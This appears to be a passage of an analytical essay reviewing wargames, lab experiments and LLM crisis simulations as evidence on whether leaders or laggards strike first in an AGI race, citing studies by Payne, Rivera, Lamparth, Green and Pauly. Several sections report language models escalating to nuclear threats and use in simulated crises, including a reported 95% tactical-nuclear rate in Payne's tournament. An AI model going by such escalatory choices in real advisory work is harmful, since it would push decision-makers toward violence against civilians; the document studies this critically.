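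Even if people in a laboratory behave exactly as the models predict, applying the result to an AI race takes care, because a declining player can be ahead or behind. A leader whose monopoly on AGI will end next year is ahead and declining, the case that worries Burdette and Demelash. A laggard whose rival is about to deploy AGI is behind and declining. A laggard that is catching up by copying is behind and rising, so it should wait. An experiment that told players only their rank would mix these cases together, and might find no effect of rank even if decline strongly encourages attacks.

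Another limitation is the low stakes in a laboratory, where a subject who miscalculates loses part of a payment, while a president might lose cities.

### The same crisis for experts and for language models

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the choices of people and language models in the same simulated crisis. The 107 human players came from government, the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and universities, and formed 21 teams. They advised the US president in a scenario set in 2026, when many small Chinese militia boats faced an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The president's priorities, in order, were to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis.

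In the first move, the teams set the rules for using a new AI weapon. The researchers randomly varied the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training. In the second move, every team learned that the weapon had malfunctioned and killed members of the Chinese militia. The researchers also randomized whether China then sought to escalate or tried to preserve the status quo. The language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, each simulated 80 games, writing out a whole team's discussion.

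China's posture changed the choices of the human teams and of both models. The weapon's accuracy had a statistically significant effect only on the models' choices, but the human teams' choices shifted in the same direction. Each model played 80 games and the humans played 21, so the difference in significance could come from sample size alone.

GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 matched the experts on 8. The models were more likely than the experts to choose the rule "hold fire unless fired upon", which lets a captain shoot back without asking Washington. They also relied more on the AI weapon. GPT-3.5 tended to let it fire by itself, and GPT-4 tended to let it pick targets but not fire. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that the models were more likely to escalate in the first move, but found no clear pattern in the second.

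GPT-3.5 opened fire on the Chinese boats about 23 more times per 100 games than GPT-4 did. Adding the president's priorities to GPT-3.5's briefing made it open fire about 17 more times per 100 games, although one of the priorities was to avoid escalation. GPT-3.5 may have given the most weight to the first priority, protecting American lives, and interpreted it as a reason to shoot.

The models wrote poor discussions, in which the simulated players made short statements and almost always agreed. The researchers call this a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the results. This is a serious weakness for studying first moves, because in a real crisis it might matter a great deal whether a pacifist or a sociopath is in charge.

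### A cautious council and an attack

George Mason University adapted Stanford's materials to run a version of the same Taiwan crisis and got the opposite result. Jaffer and Jones (2024) describe the December 2023 game in *Artificial Instinct*. Two committees advised the American president at the same time. People sat on one, and GPT-4 played every member of the other. A team of university staff played China and answered each committee separately.

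The crisis began when an American destroyer broke down in the strait and Chinese ships blocked an attempt to help it. The human committee threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations, imposed broad sanctions and escorted shipping through a Chinese blockade. GPT-4 tended to choose high-level talks and legal remedies, though it signalled late in the game that it might escalate. When China attacked an American satellite, the human committee called it an act of war, while GPT-4 explored legal options.

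The Chinese team backed down against the human committee, but against GPT-4's committee it decided to attack the Taiwanese islands of Kinmen and Matsu to prepare for an invasion. Jaffer and Jones think GPT-4's caution encouraged the attack.

This is one game with one model, and its Chinese team consisted of Americans guessing what Beijing would do. The team also joined some conversations during the human committee's meetings, so it may have judged the humans' resolve from more than their moves. If Jaffer and Jones are right, though, appearing harmless is risky for a leader in an AI race. Restraint may reassure a laggard that fears domination, but a laggard that sees something worth seizing may treat it as an opportunity.

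### Twenty-one nuclear crises

Much of the worry about language models in crises goes back to *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). According to a summary in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), the researchers put five models through a simulated 14-day crisis. The models responded to each other by choosing from 27 actions, from negotiating to starting a war. All five were prone to sudden escalation, even to nuclear weapons, and the researchers found no pattern that would predict it. GPT-4-Base, which escalated most, was the only model without further training on human ratings of its answers.

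Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran a longer and more detailed experiment with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

The models led two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Alpha had better technology and more warheads, while Beta had a much larger army. Seven scenarios gave them different reasons to fight, such as a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, or a report that the other side was about to launch its missiles.

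In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next action, announced what they intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities. The models saw only a description of each option, not its value, which ranged from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war.

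Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games (95%). The exception was a game that GPT-5.2 played against itself. In 76% of the games, at least one side threatened the other's cities. All-out nuclear attacks occurred three times. Two were accidents caused by a rule that sometimes escalated a nuclear-level action beyond what the model had chosen.

The figure of 95% may be too high, because Payne counts every action with a hidden value of 450 or more as tactical use, and two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are only threats. He mentions three cases of such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If nobody went on to use one in those games, the true share is 17 of 21, or 81%, which is still very high.

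Threats seldom worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight concession options, even the symbolic ones, and even when it was losing badly. Human players do sometimes concede. In the detailed game of Intelligence Rising, the players representing the United States tried to place their country under a coalition led by China. Models that never concede will probably underestimate how often a losing side would settle.

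The scoring also encouraged escalation. Territory moved towards whichever side had chosen the higher action, in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game. Threats against cities counted for much less until one side had used a nuclear weapon, and in full after that. Payne added this rule to preserve the barrier between conventional and nuclear war, but it also gave models a reason to cross the barrier, because their largest threats would then count in full. Nuclear combat wore down both armies, but the score didn't include civilian deaths, and neither do Intelligence Rising's victory conditions.

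### Did the side losing ground go first?

Payne doesn't count how often each side was first to cross each threshold. He made Alpha the aggressor in every game and instructed it to press for advantage, so the design partly determined who would start. Of the 46 accidental escalations, 34 happened to Alpha. Accidents could happen only to a side that chose a nuclear-level action, and Payne attributes the imbalance to the aggressor choosing such actions more often.

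The effect of deadlines offers better evidence about the losing side. Nine games had only a 40-turn limit, while the other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. A side could still win early by taking a five-point lead. Otherwise, the side with more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines than in games without them.

| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
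|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Share of games in which it reached tactical nuclear use | 17% | 100% |
| Median of its highest action in each game | 175 (moves nuclear weapons forward) | 900 (between threatening cities and a final warning) |

In one crisis with a 12-turn limit, Claude was close to a complete victory at turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won. In the race for minerals, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn. It reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that the alternative was certain defeat, so it launched a tactical strike and won.

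Being behind with no time left explains escalation much better than being behind alone. A losing model escalated sharply when the game had a known end. In open-ended games, GPT-5.2 held back while it was losing, and kept losing. Claude was more aggressive in those games and won all six it played against the other models.

Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from the effect of the stories that came with them. In one of the deadline scenarios, losing meant the overthrow of the government, and in another it meant annihilation. A cleaner test would use the same story with and without a deadline.

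Two of the scenarios set a rising power against a declining one, which makes them the closest to an AI race. In one, Alpha was the challenger and Beta the established power, and in the other they swapped roles. Payne reports that every game with these scenarios included arguments for acting before the balance of power shifted. He concludes that these games strongly support the theory that rising powers take risks and declining powers fight to keep their status.

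That support is weaker than it looks. At most six of the 21 games used these scenarios. The models also seem to have been repeating their instructions, since Claude wrote in its reasoning that the scenario "explicitly states this opportunity may not come again". Alpha was the aggressor in both versions, so a finding that aggressors escalated faster doesn't show whether rising or declining powers did.

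In one game that Claude played against itself, Alpha was only about one point of territory from total defeat by the fifth turn. On the seventh, it threatened Beta's cities while Beta made a much weaker threat, and Alpha won at once. Alpha was the losing side, the rising power and the appointed aggressor, so any of the three could explain its escalation equally well. Payne has published his code and full results, so anyone could record who crossed each threshold first and whether that side was losing ground at the time.

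### Changing the objective

A 2026 War on the Rocks essay describes a test with quite different results. AI models played Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states whose long-standing border dispute had become a military crisis. In the first version, the players set their own goals, and they demonstrated their nuclear weapons but avoided war. In the second, the organisers gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without any nuclear demonstrations. In the third, the organisers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

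Rivera's and Payne's results had led the essay's team to expect escalation from the start. The essay suggests that escalation may depend more on the game's objectives than on the models' character. Panda and Reddie had proposed another explanation, that the models learned from texts full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy, with relatively little about backing down.

The test involved only a few runs of each version, and according to the essay, it can't settle the question. The essay's game also differed from Payne's in two ways at once. Players had no set goals in the first two versions, and they could write any move they liked instead of choosing from a menu. A menu of 30 options that includes ten ways to threaten or use nuclear weapons may suggest moves a player would not otherwise consider.

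Payne's own results support both explanations, the game and the model. The same model with the same forces behaved very differently when the scenario changed, and different models behaved differently in the same scenario. In the test of an alliance, Claude and Gemini reached the level of threatening cities within 16 turns, while GPT-5.2, playing itself, went no further in 40 turns than announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

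A later game at George Mason suggests that instructions can restrain a model too. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes how ChatGPT played Russia against fifteen NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives in November 2025. The crisis began when a Russian drilling platform anchored in Norwegian waters near Svalbard. The organisers' prompt included a penalty for escalation, based on the risks of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home.

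The model blocked a Norwegian boarding party with armed coast guard ships, cut oil exports and staged media footage, but stayed below open conflict for all five turns and never made a nuclear threat. Experts on Russia thought it was too rational, since real Russian leaders take more risks and make more dramatic gestures. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the penalty and partly to how models learn from written text.

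In a game about an AI race, telling players in the briefing that second place means the end of their state may be enough to make them attack. If the briefing tells them only that the rival is ahead, they have to judge how bad that is, and their judgment is more informative.

### More models, and unstable answers

Other researchers have since tested many more models. The largest of these studies, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and, in some versions, added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake. They asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

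In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Gemini had the highest rate of nuclear use (1.9%) and also the highest rate of not escalating at all (58%).

These rates are far lower than Payne's 95% partly because they are measured per decision rather than per game. A game in Payne's tournament lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two sides together made about 31 decisions. If a model had a 1.9% chance of choosing nuclear use at each decision, about 45% of games of that length would include at least one nuclear strike. The remaining gap could come from the deadlines, the scoring or the way one side's threats provoke the other.

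The answers were also unstable. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the questions about escalation, even though only the order of the options changed between runs. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. They may have learned this from what people write about North Korea, so a model that plays Xi Jinping may likewise reproduce what its sources say about him.

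Small changes in a prompt's wording or language can have large effects on escalation. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when the prompt led them to reason in Japanese than when they reasoned in English. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which used a dispute over Greenland's sovereignty, all eight models escalated more when the prompt primed them to think about coercion. Emphasizing law and self-determination strongly reduced escalation.

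The second study gives a probability of less than one in 10<sup>300</sup> that its coercion result arose by chance. Probabilities this small come from running models many times. The War on the Rocks essay compares the problem to a butcher with his thumb on the scale, who can weigh the steak a hundred times and get a precise but wrong answer. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) avoids the problem by claiming less. It tests how models react to features of a situation that matter in theories of international relations, and its stated aim isn't to show that models behave like human leaders or states.

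Some patterns do appear in both people and models. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026) compared several models with human participants in geopolitical simulations. Actions became more severe from the first round to the second for the people and for every model, though by different amounts. In political decisions, most of the models favoured diplomacy and coordination, as the people did. In economic decisions, some models chose sanctions where people preferred to align with their partners. Because a model can match people on one kind of choice and differ on another in the same game, whether they agree on launching the first attack has to be checked directly.

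### What applies to an AI race

None of the two-state crises in these experiments was a race to build AI, and in most of them the organisers decided in advance who would be hostile.

| Crisis | What the sides were contesting | Where the first hostile step came from |
|---|---|---|
| Green State and Purple State | A small ally's waters | The script, for Purple State |
| The carrier group and the militia boats | The Taiwan Strait | The players could open fire in the first move, and the script then had the American weapon kill militia members |
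| The stranded destroyer | The Taiwan Strait | The script, for China, after which people played China freely |
| Alpha and Beta | Territory, as a stand-in for any advantage | Instructions that made Alpha the aggressor |
| Red and Blue | A border | The players, though in the third version the organisers told Red to get its way |
| The drilling platform | Norwegian waters | The script, for Russia |

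The closest analogue to a preventive attack on a rival's AI programme is a set of 25 scenarios in the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues. In these, the model advises a state on whether to intervene against another state's nuclear programme at a high level, at a middle level or not at all. Only 5 of the 28 pairs of models gave significantly different answers, compared with 27 of 28 on escalation, though the smaller number of scenarios makes differences harder to detect. Researchers could adapt the scenarios by replacing the nuclear programme with a data centre.

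Other experiments use a simplified AI race in which developers choose between careful work and faster work that might end in disaster. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compared language models with people in these races and found that the models adopted extreme policies, while people varied more. The result in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) makes sense, because a developer that can't win by working carefully loses little by taking the faster, riskier route.

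Rushing doesn't belong on the escalation ladder because it isn't an attack, but it could cause one. If laggards cut corners when they fall behind, a leader that expects this may sabotage a laggard's programme to prevent an accident, and so escalate first. Rushing by laggards could therefore lead to a first strike by either side.

The deadline effect is probably the most relevant of Payne's results, if it also occurs in people. A real race has no final turn, but a laggard may see its rival's deployment of AGI as one. That depends on how visible and sudden the deployment is. If Mazarr is right that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, the laggard would be more like GPT-5.2 in the games without a deadline, where it kept waiting while its position got worse.

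An experiment aimed at the AI race would need to vary separately whether a team is ahead or behind and whether its position is improving or getting worse. The same teams can be used to study both questions, so this wouldn't require twice as many players. If 160 teams are split evenly at random among the four combinations, 80 are ahead and 80 behind, and 80 are rising and 80 declining. Researchers could try out the briefings on language models first, remove any wording that by itself decides the result, and save the experts' limited time for the final version.

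## How well role-played choices predict real ones

Even 160 teams of experts would only show what people do in a role-play. Nobody can check directly whether a president or a Chinese general secretary would do the same, because no government has yet faced the decision. As an indirect check, some researchers have had people role-play real disputes whose outcomes the researchers already knew, and others have compared declassified government wargames with what happened afterwards.

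### Disputes with known endings

In 1999, New Zealand's government split the rest of its state electricity generator into three companies. To predict how they would behave, executives at Contact Energy, a private rival, played the managers of the generating companies in simulated electricity trading. They behaved so differently from what they had expected that Contact ignored the result. The role-play turned out to be right, and Contact's trading manager later said that ignoring it had hurt the company.

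*Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002) compares three ways of predicting what people in a conflict will decide. It uses six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise. Each came with a written description, a set of roles and a list of three to six possible decisions, including the one actually made.

For the unaided forecasts, 290 people read the descriptions and picked the decision they thought most likely. Twenty-one game theorists did the same by email. Another 933 people, mostly university students, formed groups and each took one role. They negotiated until they agreed or ran out of time, and Green counted each group's decision as a forecast. For four of the conflicts, most of the unaided forecasts and all the role-plays came from earlier work by J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher at the Wharton School.

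| Conflict (share of forecasts that were correct) | Guessing | Unaided | Game theorists | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists demand financial support from a government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| A manufacturer proposes a distribution deal | 33% | 5% | 31% | 75% |
| American football players demand a share of revenue | 25% | 27% | 29% | 60% |
| A steel company's managers disagree about an investment | 33% | 29% | 22% | 59% |
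| A drug company's board decides about a disputed product | 20% | 34% | 84% | 76% |
| Nurses strike over pay | 33% | 68% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 27% | 28% | 37% | 64% |

People who only read about the conflicts did no better on average than chance. The game theorists did better, but only because of the drug company conflict, where one side, the customers, was absent. In the other five conflicts, according to *Role Play Works*, the game theorists were right 28% of the time, the unaided students 27% and the role-plays 61%. *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement* (Green, 2004) tested eight conflicts, five of them from the earlier research, and found almost the same result, with game theorists right 31% of the time, unaided students 32% and role-plays 62%.

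The role-plays were short and the players were mostly amateurs. One class had little more than half an hour for the steel case. In another session, Green gave the leading parts to students who saw themselves as natural leaders or experts in quantitative analysis, and their groups did about as well as groups with randomly assigned parts (five of eight were right, against five of nine). So a game about an AI race isn't worthless just because students play it in an afternoon.

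The drug case was the only conflict in which role-players had nobody to negotiate with, and the only one in which the theorists predicted the outcome better than they did. One case is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that role-play works because people react to each other. One-sided exercises such as RAND's, in which nobody in the room reacts on China's behalf, may therefore predict real choices less well.

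### How far Green's result carries

In *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, Armstrong argued that biases in Green's design favoured the game theorists, so the real advantage of role-play was probably larger than Green had found. Armstrong was a friendly critic who had worked with Green and supplied much of the data.

The tests probably also make role-play look more accurate than it would be in an AI race. Every participant saw a list of decisions that included the right answer, and Green told the role-players that they would have to match their result to one of the options. The designer of a game about AGI has no such list, so a real first move that the designer didn't foresee can appear in the game only if a player invents it.

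The conflicts were also very different from war. Knowledge at Wharton describes them as labour, commercial and civil disputes. A student in New Zealand or Pennsylvania can imagine fairly well how a nurse or a football player thinks about money, and has probably argued about it too. Few people have comparable experience to draw on when they play the head of the Chinese Communist Party deciding whether to bomb a data centre.

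Green also tested predictions of how disputes ended, whereas escalation research is about who did something hostile first. A role-play could correctly end in a strike by the nurses, for example, but have the managers walk out of the talks first when in reality the union did.

In the artists' protest, the weakest role-play result, the real government gave in to the artists' demands. Only 29% of the groups chose that outcome, though nearly all the others chose something close to it. This is a small hint that role-players tend to hold out a little longer than real governments. They may find it harder to concede because conceding in a game feels like losing, while a real official can see it as a way to make a problem go away.

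### Realism without prediction

*Wargaming for International Relations research* (Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider, 2022) makes the main academic case for treating wargames as evidence. It recommends them for studying rare events and subjects where evidence is hard to observe, and an AI race fits both descriptions well. The argument rests on ecological validity, meaning how closely people's behaviour in a test matches their behaviour in the real world.

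Tecott (2022), in *Article Review 157*, reports four reasons to expect choices in wargames to match real ones closely. Wargames absorb players more than questionnaires do. Senior players resemble real decision-makers more than ordinary survey respondents do. Players argue with each other, as real advisers do, and they have to live with the consequences of their choices. Games about AI vary in how many of these advantages they have. Intelligence Rising has interaction and consequences, but few players who have held high office. RAND's exercises have included some former officials, but the consequences are scripted.

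Lin-Greenberg and colleagues say that wargames are better at explaining why something happened than at predicting what will happen, and they advise designers to "strive for realism, not prediction". Rachel Tecott, of the US Naval War College, thinks this underrates the method. She argues that if a game identifies what causes people to attack, it should also improve estimates of how likely they are to attack. She accepts that nobody should forecast a war from a single game, but she thinks a well-designed experiment, repeated many times, should change a researcher's estimate of the effect of a given cause.

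Tecott's argument seems right, but no game about an AI race has yet met its standard. Until one does, the reasons players give are more trustworthy than the frequency of their attacks. A real government could plausibly reason like the runner-up teams that say they attacked because they expected to lose their form of government for good, but how often it would act on that reasoning depends on what the game left out.

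### The Vietnam games

The best-known success for government wargaming is Sigma, a series of secret Pentagon games about Vietnam played between 1962 and 1967. The archive entry for the Joint War Games Agency's *Sigma I-64 Final Report* (1964) describes a game with three teams of about 15 people, held on 6–9 April 1964, four months before the Gulf of Tonkin incident. The organisers judged the results themselves, without fixed rules, a method called free adjudication.

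In one wargame, the American team (Blue) bombed North Vietnam, expecting it to call off the guerrillas in the South. Harold Ford, a CIA officer who was present, recalls in *The US Decision to Go Big in Vietnam* that North Vietnam took heavy damage and increased its military pressure on the South. The Americans then had to either expand the war and perhaps bring in China, or back down and lose prestige. General Curtis LeMay, the head of the Air Force, angrily claimed that somebody had rigged the game. When more senior officials played a second version in September, it ended in much the same way.

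The Vietnam wargames as a whole were very accurate. Schneider and Ganz (2024) report in *The Wargames That Prophesized America's Defeat in Vietnam* that game after game predicted bombing would lead to a costly quagmire, whatever the scenario and whoever played. The Hoover Institution (2024), which holds some of the records, credits the games with predicting the dates when the United States began bombing and landed Marines at Da Nang, and the eventual need for up to 500,000 troops.

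Role-play probably doesn't deserve all the credit for what the April game got right. The month before, intelligence officers from several agencies had studied the same bombing plan on paper and concluded that it would not work. Intelligence agencies were also well represented on the game's teams, so the game may partly have repeated what those analysts already thought. The players also didn't have to guess that America would bomb, because President Johnson had already ordered preparations for it.

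The forecast about public anger is less impressive because the warnings came largely from people commenting on the players' choices. Two CIA officers who played in April complained afterwards that the game had seriously underestimated the influence of Congress and public opinion, and in 1966 the organisers made a similar complaint about the American team. This suggests that players in a closed room forget about voters.

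In the Sigma games, Americans playing the weaker side did correctly portray its stubbornness. In 1962 the team playing the communists explained that its aim was to win even if it took years, while the Americans' aim seemed to be not to lose. Senior officials who believed that bombing would work could have learned from that. The games are therefore evidence against the view that Americans can never play an adversary well.

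People also remember these games because they came true. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs Hoover's wargaming programme, warned at Hoover's event against judging a game by whether it predicted the future. A fair test of predictive accuracy would count all the Pentagon's games of the period, including those about wars that never happened.

### Officials who refused to use the bomb

*Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) draws on the records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, whose players included senior officials and officers. The players chose not to launch nuclear attacks, partly because they feared retaliation, worried about their country's reputation, or thought conventional weapons would work better. Real leaders have also refrained from nuclear attacks since 1945.

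The players' restraint is useful evidence that role-play doesn't always drift towards disaster. In one game, the designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could, and the American team still saw no point in using them. Unlike these officials, the language models in Payne's tournament reached tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, by his count.

Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, admires the study but sees some weaknesses. It describes most scenarios only with short labels such as "Poland crisis", so a reader can't tell whether players were ever seriously tempted to use nuclear weapons. If the imagined crisis resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary, which NATO watched from a distance, nobody would expect players to use them. Ludvik also finds about a quarter of the study's judgments about players' motives debatable, which weakens its explanation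 of their restraint more than its finding that they were restrained.

Months before the Cuban Missile Crisis, the Pentagon aide John McNaughton played in games designed by the economist Thomas Schelling. During the crisis he remarked that it "sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". He was describing how the crisis felt, and his remark doesn't show that the games had predicted anyone's choices.

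### Which way the errors run

Players face no real consequences for ordering a missile strike. This should make attacks more common in games than in reality, especially by the side that is behind in the race, which has little left to lose in the game.

Pauly's officials were restrained even though the cities at risk were imaginary, so low stakes don't always lead players to escalate. The officials did have other things at stake, such as their standing with the colleagues and superiors who were watching. Students and conference guests have less standing to lose. Games also leave out some of the pressures that would push a real leader towards war, such as a grieving public, a rival who calls him weak or a third night without sleep. Tecott considers it a leap to assume that players would think like policymakers under such stress, and her objection applies whether the players escalate or show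 restraint.

Wargames give players a strong bias towards acting that runs contrary to reality, according to the War on the Rocks essay about changing a player's objective. Governments often study a problem and do nothing, but that makes for a dull turn in a game. Games also compress months into hours. *Crisis Management Needs a Makeover*, also in War on the Rocks, notes that two hours, including audience questions, were too few for a CSIS simulation of an East China Sea crisis to explore many alternative paths. It adds that the simulation achieved its designers' main goal, which was to get the audience to think about crisis management.

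Military games can run for much longer. Global 21 brought more than 700 people to the US Naval War College for nine 20-hour days, according to Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk. That one game took about 180 hours, nearly as long as the facilitators of Intelligence Rising spent on all 43 of their games. Green's half-hour role-plays predicted real decisions well, but every dispute he used had reached the point where someone had to make a decision. In an AI race, one thing the players disagree about is whether anyone has to decide now.

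Haste makes both sides attack more often in wargames than they would in reality. It also makes peaceful options look worse than they are, because a treaty takes years to negotiate and verify, while an attack fits into one turn.

A known ending is the bias that most weakens the finding that laggards attack, because it mainly affects the losing side. CSIS's *Shadow Risk* points out that real crises tend to be continuous, with each side's behaviour depending on what it expects the other to do later. On the fixed last turn of a game, there are no later moves to consider. Payne's results with GPT-5.2 show that this can strongly affect at least a language model's choices.

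Suppose a team gains 25 points by attacking, then loses 10 in every later turn as its victim retaliates. An attack with three turns still to come loses the team 5 points overall, while an attack on the last turn gains it 25. If the facilitator instead ends the game with a one-in-four probability after each turn, players can always expect three more turns on average, so attacking at any point has an expected loss of 5 points. Organisers could do this by drawing coloured counters from a bag, as long as the schedule allows for games of different lengths.

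Pauly found that senior players were much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. If the difference still holds, games that rely on students and young professionals exaggerate escalation. Reddie (2024) lists the difference between "elite" and "non-elite" play among the method's open questions.

Green's finding that students predict well is consistent with Pauly's, because students may play nurses well but generals badly. Officials can also be biased. Several who played the Sigma games had firm views on bombing, and an official who has spent a career preparing to fight China may assume the worst about its actions. Players who work on AI risk, who were common in Intelligence Rising, are likely to believe that AGI will be decisive. That belief is the most likely to make losing the race seem fatal, so these players will probably attack more often than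 a typical cabinet would.

### Restraint that looked like an attack

Americans usually play China in American games, and it is hard to say which way this skews the results. CNAS, a Washington think tank, noted that American scholars and practitioners had based their understanding of Chinese thinking about escalation largely on a few studies. But in an exercise on China's options over Taiwan, described in War on the Rocks, participants decided that attacking American forces made little strategic sense for Beijing. According to the article, American planning concentrates too much on invasion, the war that the United States would rather fight. A game that opens with a Chinese invasion therefore probably makes China look more likely to strike first than it is.

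An American playing China from a briefing paper can't easily reproduce the reactions of real Chinese participants. In War on the Rocks' *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability*, Michael Swaine, an American specialist on China, describes a closed-door crisis simulation he helped organise in the 2010s with American and Chinese teams. It was part of a long-term project funded by the US military. During a simulated maritime dispute between China and the Philippines, the Americans moved an aircraft carrier away from the area to reassure Beijing. This deeply alarmed the Chinese team, which thought the carrier was now ideally placed to launch combat operations and harder to hit.

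Both readings of the carrier's withdrawal were reasonable, because the carrier was both less provocative and safer further away. The Chinese team had no reason to assume that the withdrawal was meant to calm things down. An American playing China might have noticed the military advantage too, but would have known the intent from years of watching American crisis management.

Many moves in an AI race have the same double meaning. Suppose the leader moves its most advanced models to bunkers, hoping to make an attack pointless and a crisis calmer. A laggard may think the leader is protecting itself from retaliation before launching an attack. If the laggard then sabotages the bunkers, the leader will consider it an unprovoked first strike, though the laggard meant it as a response. This misunderstanding is less likely in a game where Americans play both sides.

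So games without Chinese players probably have too few accidental escalations, even if they have too many deliberate ones. Swaine's story is one episode from one simulation, and it is about ships, but it is still the best available evidence that a mixed game can go wrong in ways an all-American game would miss.

### The nuclear record

Nuclear weapons are the nearest historical comparison to AGI, because states have considered attacking each other's nuclear programmes and have sometimes done so. Those cases look different from the results of Intelligence Rising.

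| Year | Possible or actual attacker | Programme | Attacker's position | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–64 | United States | China's, before its first bomb | Far ahead | Officials debated a strike and rejected it |
| 1969 | Soviet Union | China's, after its first bombs | Far ahead | Moscow sounded out other governments about a strike but did not attack |
| 1980 | Iran | Iraq's Osirak reactor | Behind, with its own programme stalled | Aircraft caused light damage, a week into a war that Iraq had started |
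| 1981 | Israel | Osirak again | Ahead, with an undeclared arsenal | Aircraft destroyed the reactor |
| 1991 | Iraq | Israel's Dimona reactor | Behind | Missiles missed, during the Gulf War |
| 2025 | Israel, then the United States | Iran's enrichment sites | Ahead | Aircraft and missiles damaged the sites |

States that were ahead launched the attacks that started new rounds of fighting. States that were behind attacked nuclear sites only in wars that had already begun. Less severe forms of escalation follow a similar pattern. Soviet spies stole designs from the American bomb project while the Soviet Union was behind. Decades later Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked centrifuges in Iran, whose nuclear program was behind theirs.

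This historical record counts against any general rule that the side behind in an arms race strikes first. It also supports Burdette and Demelash, who expect a state to fight harder to keep a monopoly than to stop a rival from getting one. Most importantly, it suggests that Intelligence Rising has a serious gap, because the game has no category for attacks by front-runners, and those are the attacks that have actually happened.

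The American debate over China's nuclear program is the most instructive case, because the leading country had both the motive and the means to attack and still held back. In July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, find out whether the Soviet Union would help to stop the Chinese bomb or tolerate American action against it. Nikita Khrushchev showed little interest. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a weapon than attack without provocation, and China tested one the following month. A four-hour game would have had to fit more than a year of discussion into a turn or two, and the option of doing nothing might have been dropped.

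Leading states also held back from attacking other programmes. At least eight states built nuclear weapons after the United States did, and no attack stopped any of them. Attacks on a rival's programme are rare even when the leader is much stronger, so a wargame in which they usually happen needs a good explanation of why AI is different.

Laggards in the nuclear age could seldom reach the leader's laboratories, and the leader could have answered an attack with nuclear weapons, so their restraint may show only that they were afraid. China today has nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and some of the world's best hackers, so it can attempt things that Iraq could not. Those capabilities should also restrain the United States if it leads the race. Neither Iraq in 1981 nor Iran in 2025 could retaliate with nuclear weapons, but China already had them by 1969, when the Soviet Union held back from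 attacking it. That is only one case, and Moscow had other reasons for caution.

Second place was also safer in the nuclear race than it might be in an AGI race. A state with a few nuclear weapons is fairly safe even if its rival has thousands, so the laggard's best response to a nuclear leader was usually to finish its own bomb quickly. The leader had to act before then or give up on stopping it. If AGI works as the players of Intelligence Rising believed, a second-best system offers no such protection, and the laggard's last chance to act comes before the leader finishes. We can learn little about that situation from the nuclear record. If Fearon is right that AGI won't disarm a nuclear power, the comparison holds better, and a laggard should keep working, as China did in 1964.

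The targets also differ. Israel could halt Iraq's nuclear project for years by destroying one building. No single strike would do the same to the hundreds of AI sites Mazarr describes, and software, unlike a reactor, can be copied to a new site. This makes a successful attack harder for both sides, so it should reduce the number of attacks without changing which side makes them.

### What would count as evidence on first moves

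A game is evidence about real behaviour only if its outcome depends on how the real actors would behave. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that a real laggard would strike first in a certain crisis. In one game, laggard teams strike 60% of the time if real laggards would, and 15% of the time if they wouldn't. A strike in that game should raise the analyst's estimate to 63%. In a second game, the rules reward a losing team for attacking, so the two rates are 90% and 75%, and a strike should raise the estimate only to 34%. Playing the second game 43 times doesn't help, because nobody knows the two rates precisely enough to tell which one the results match.

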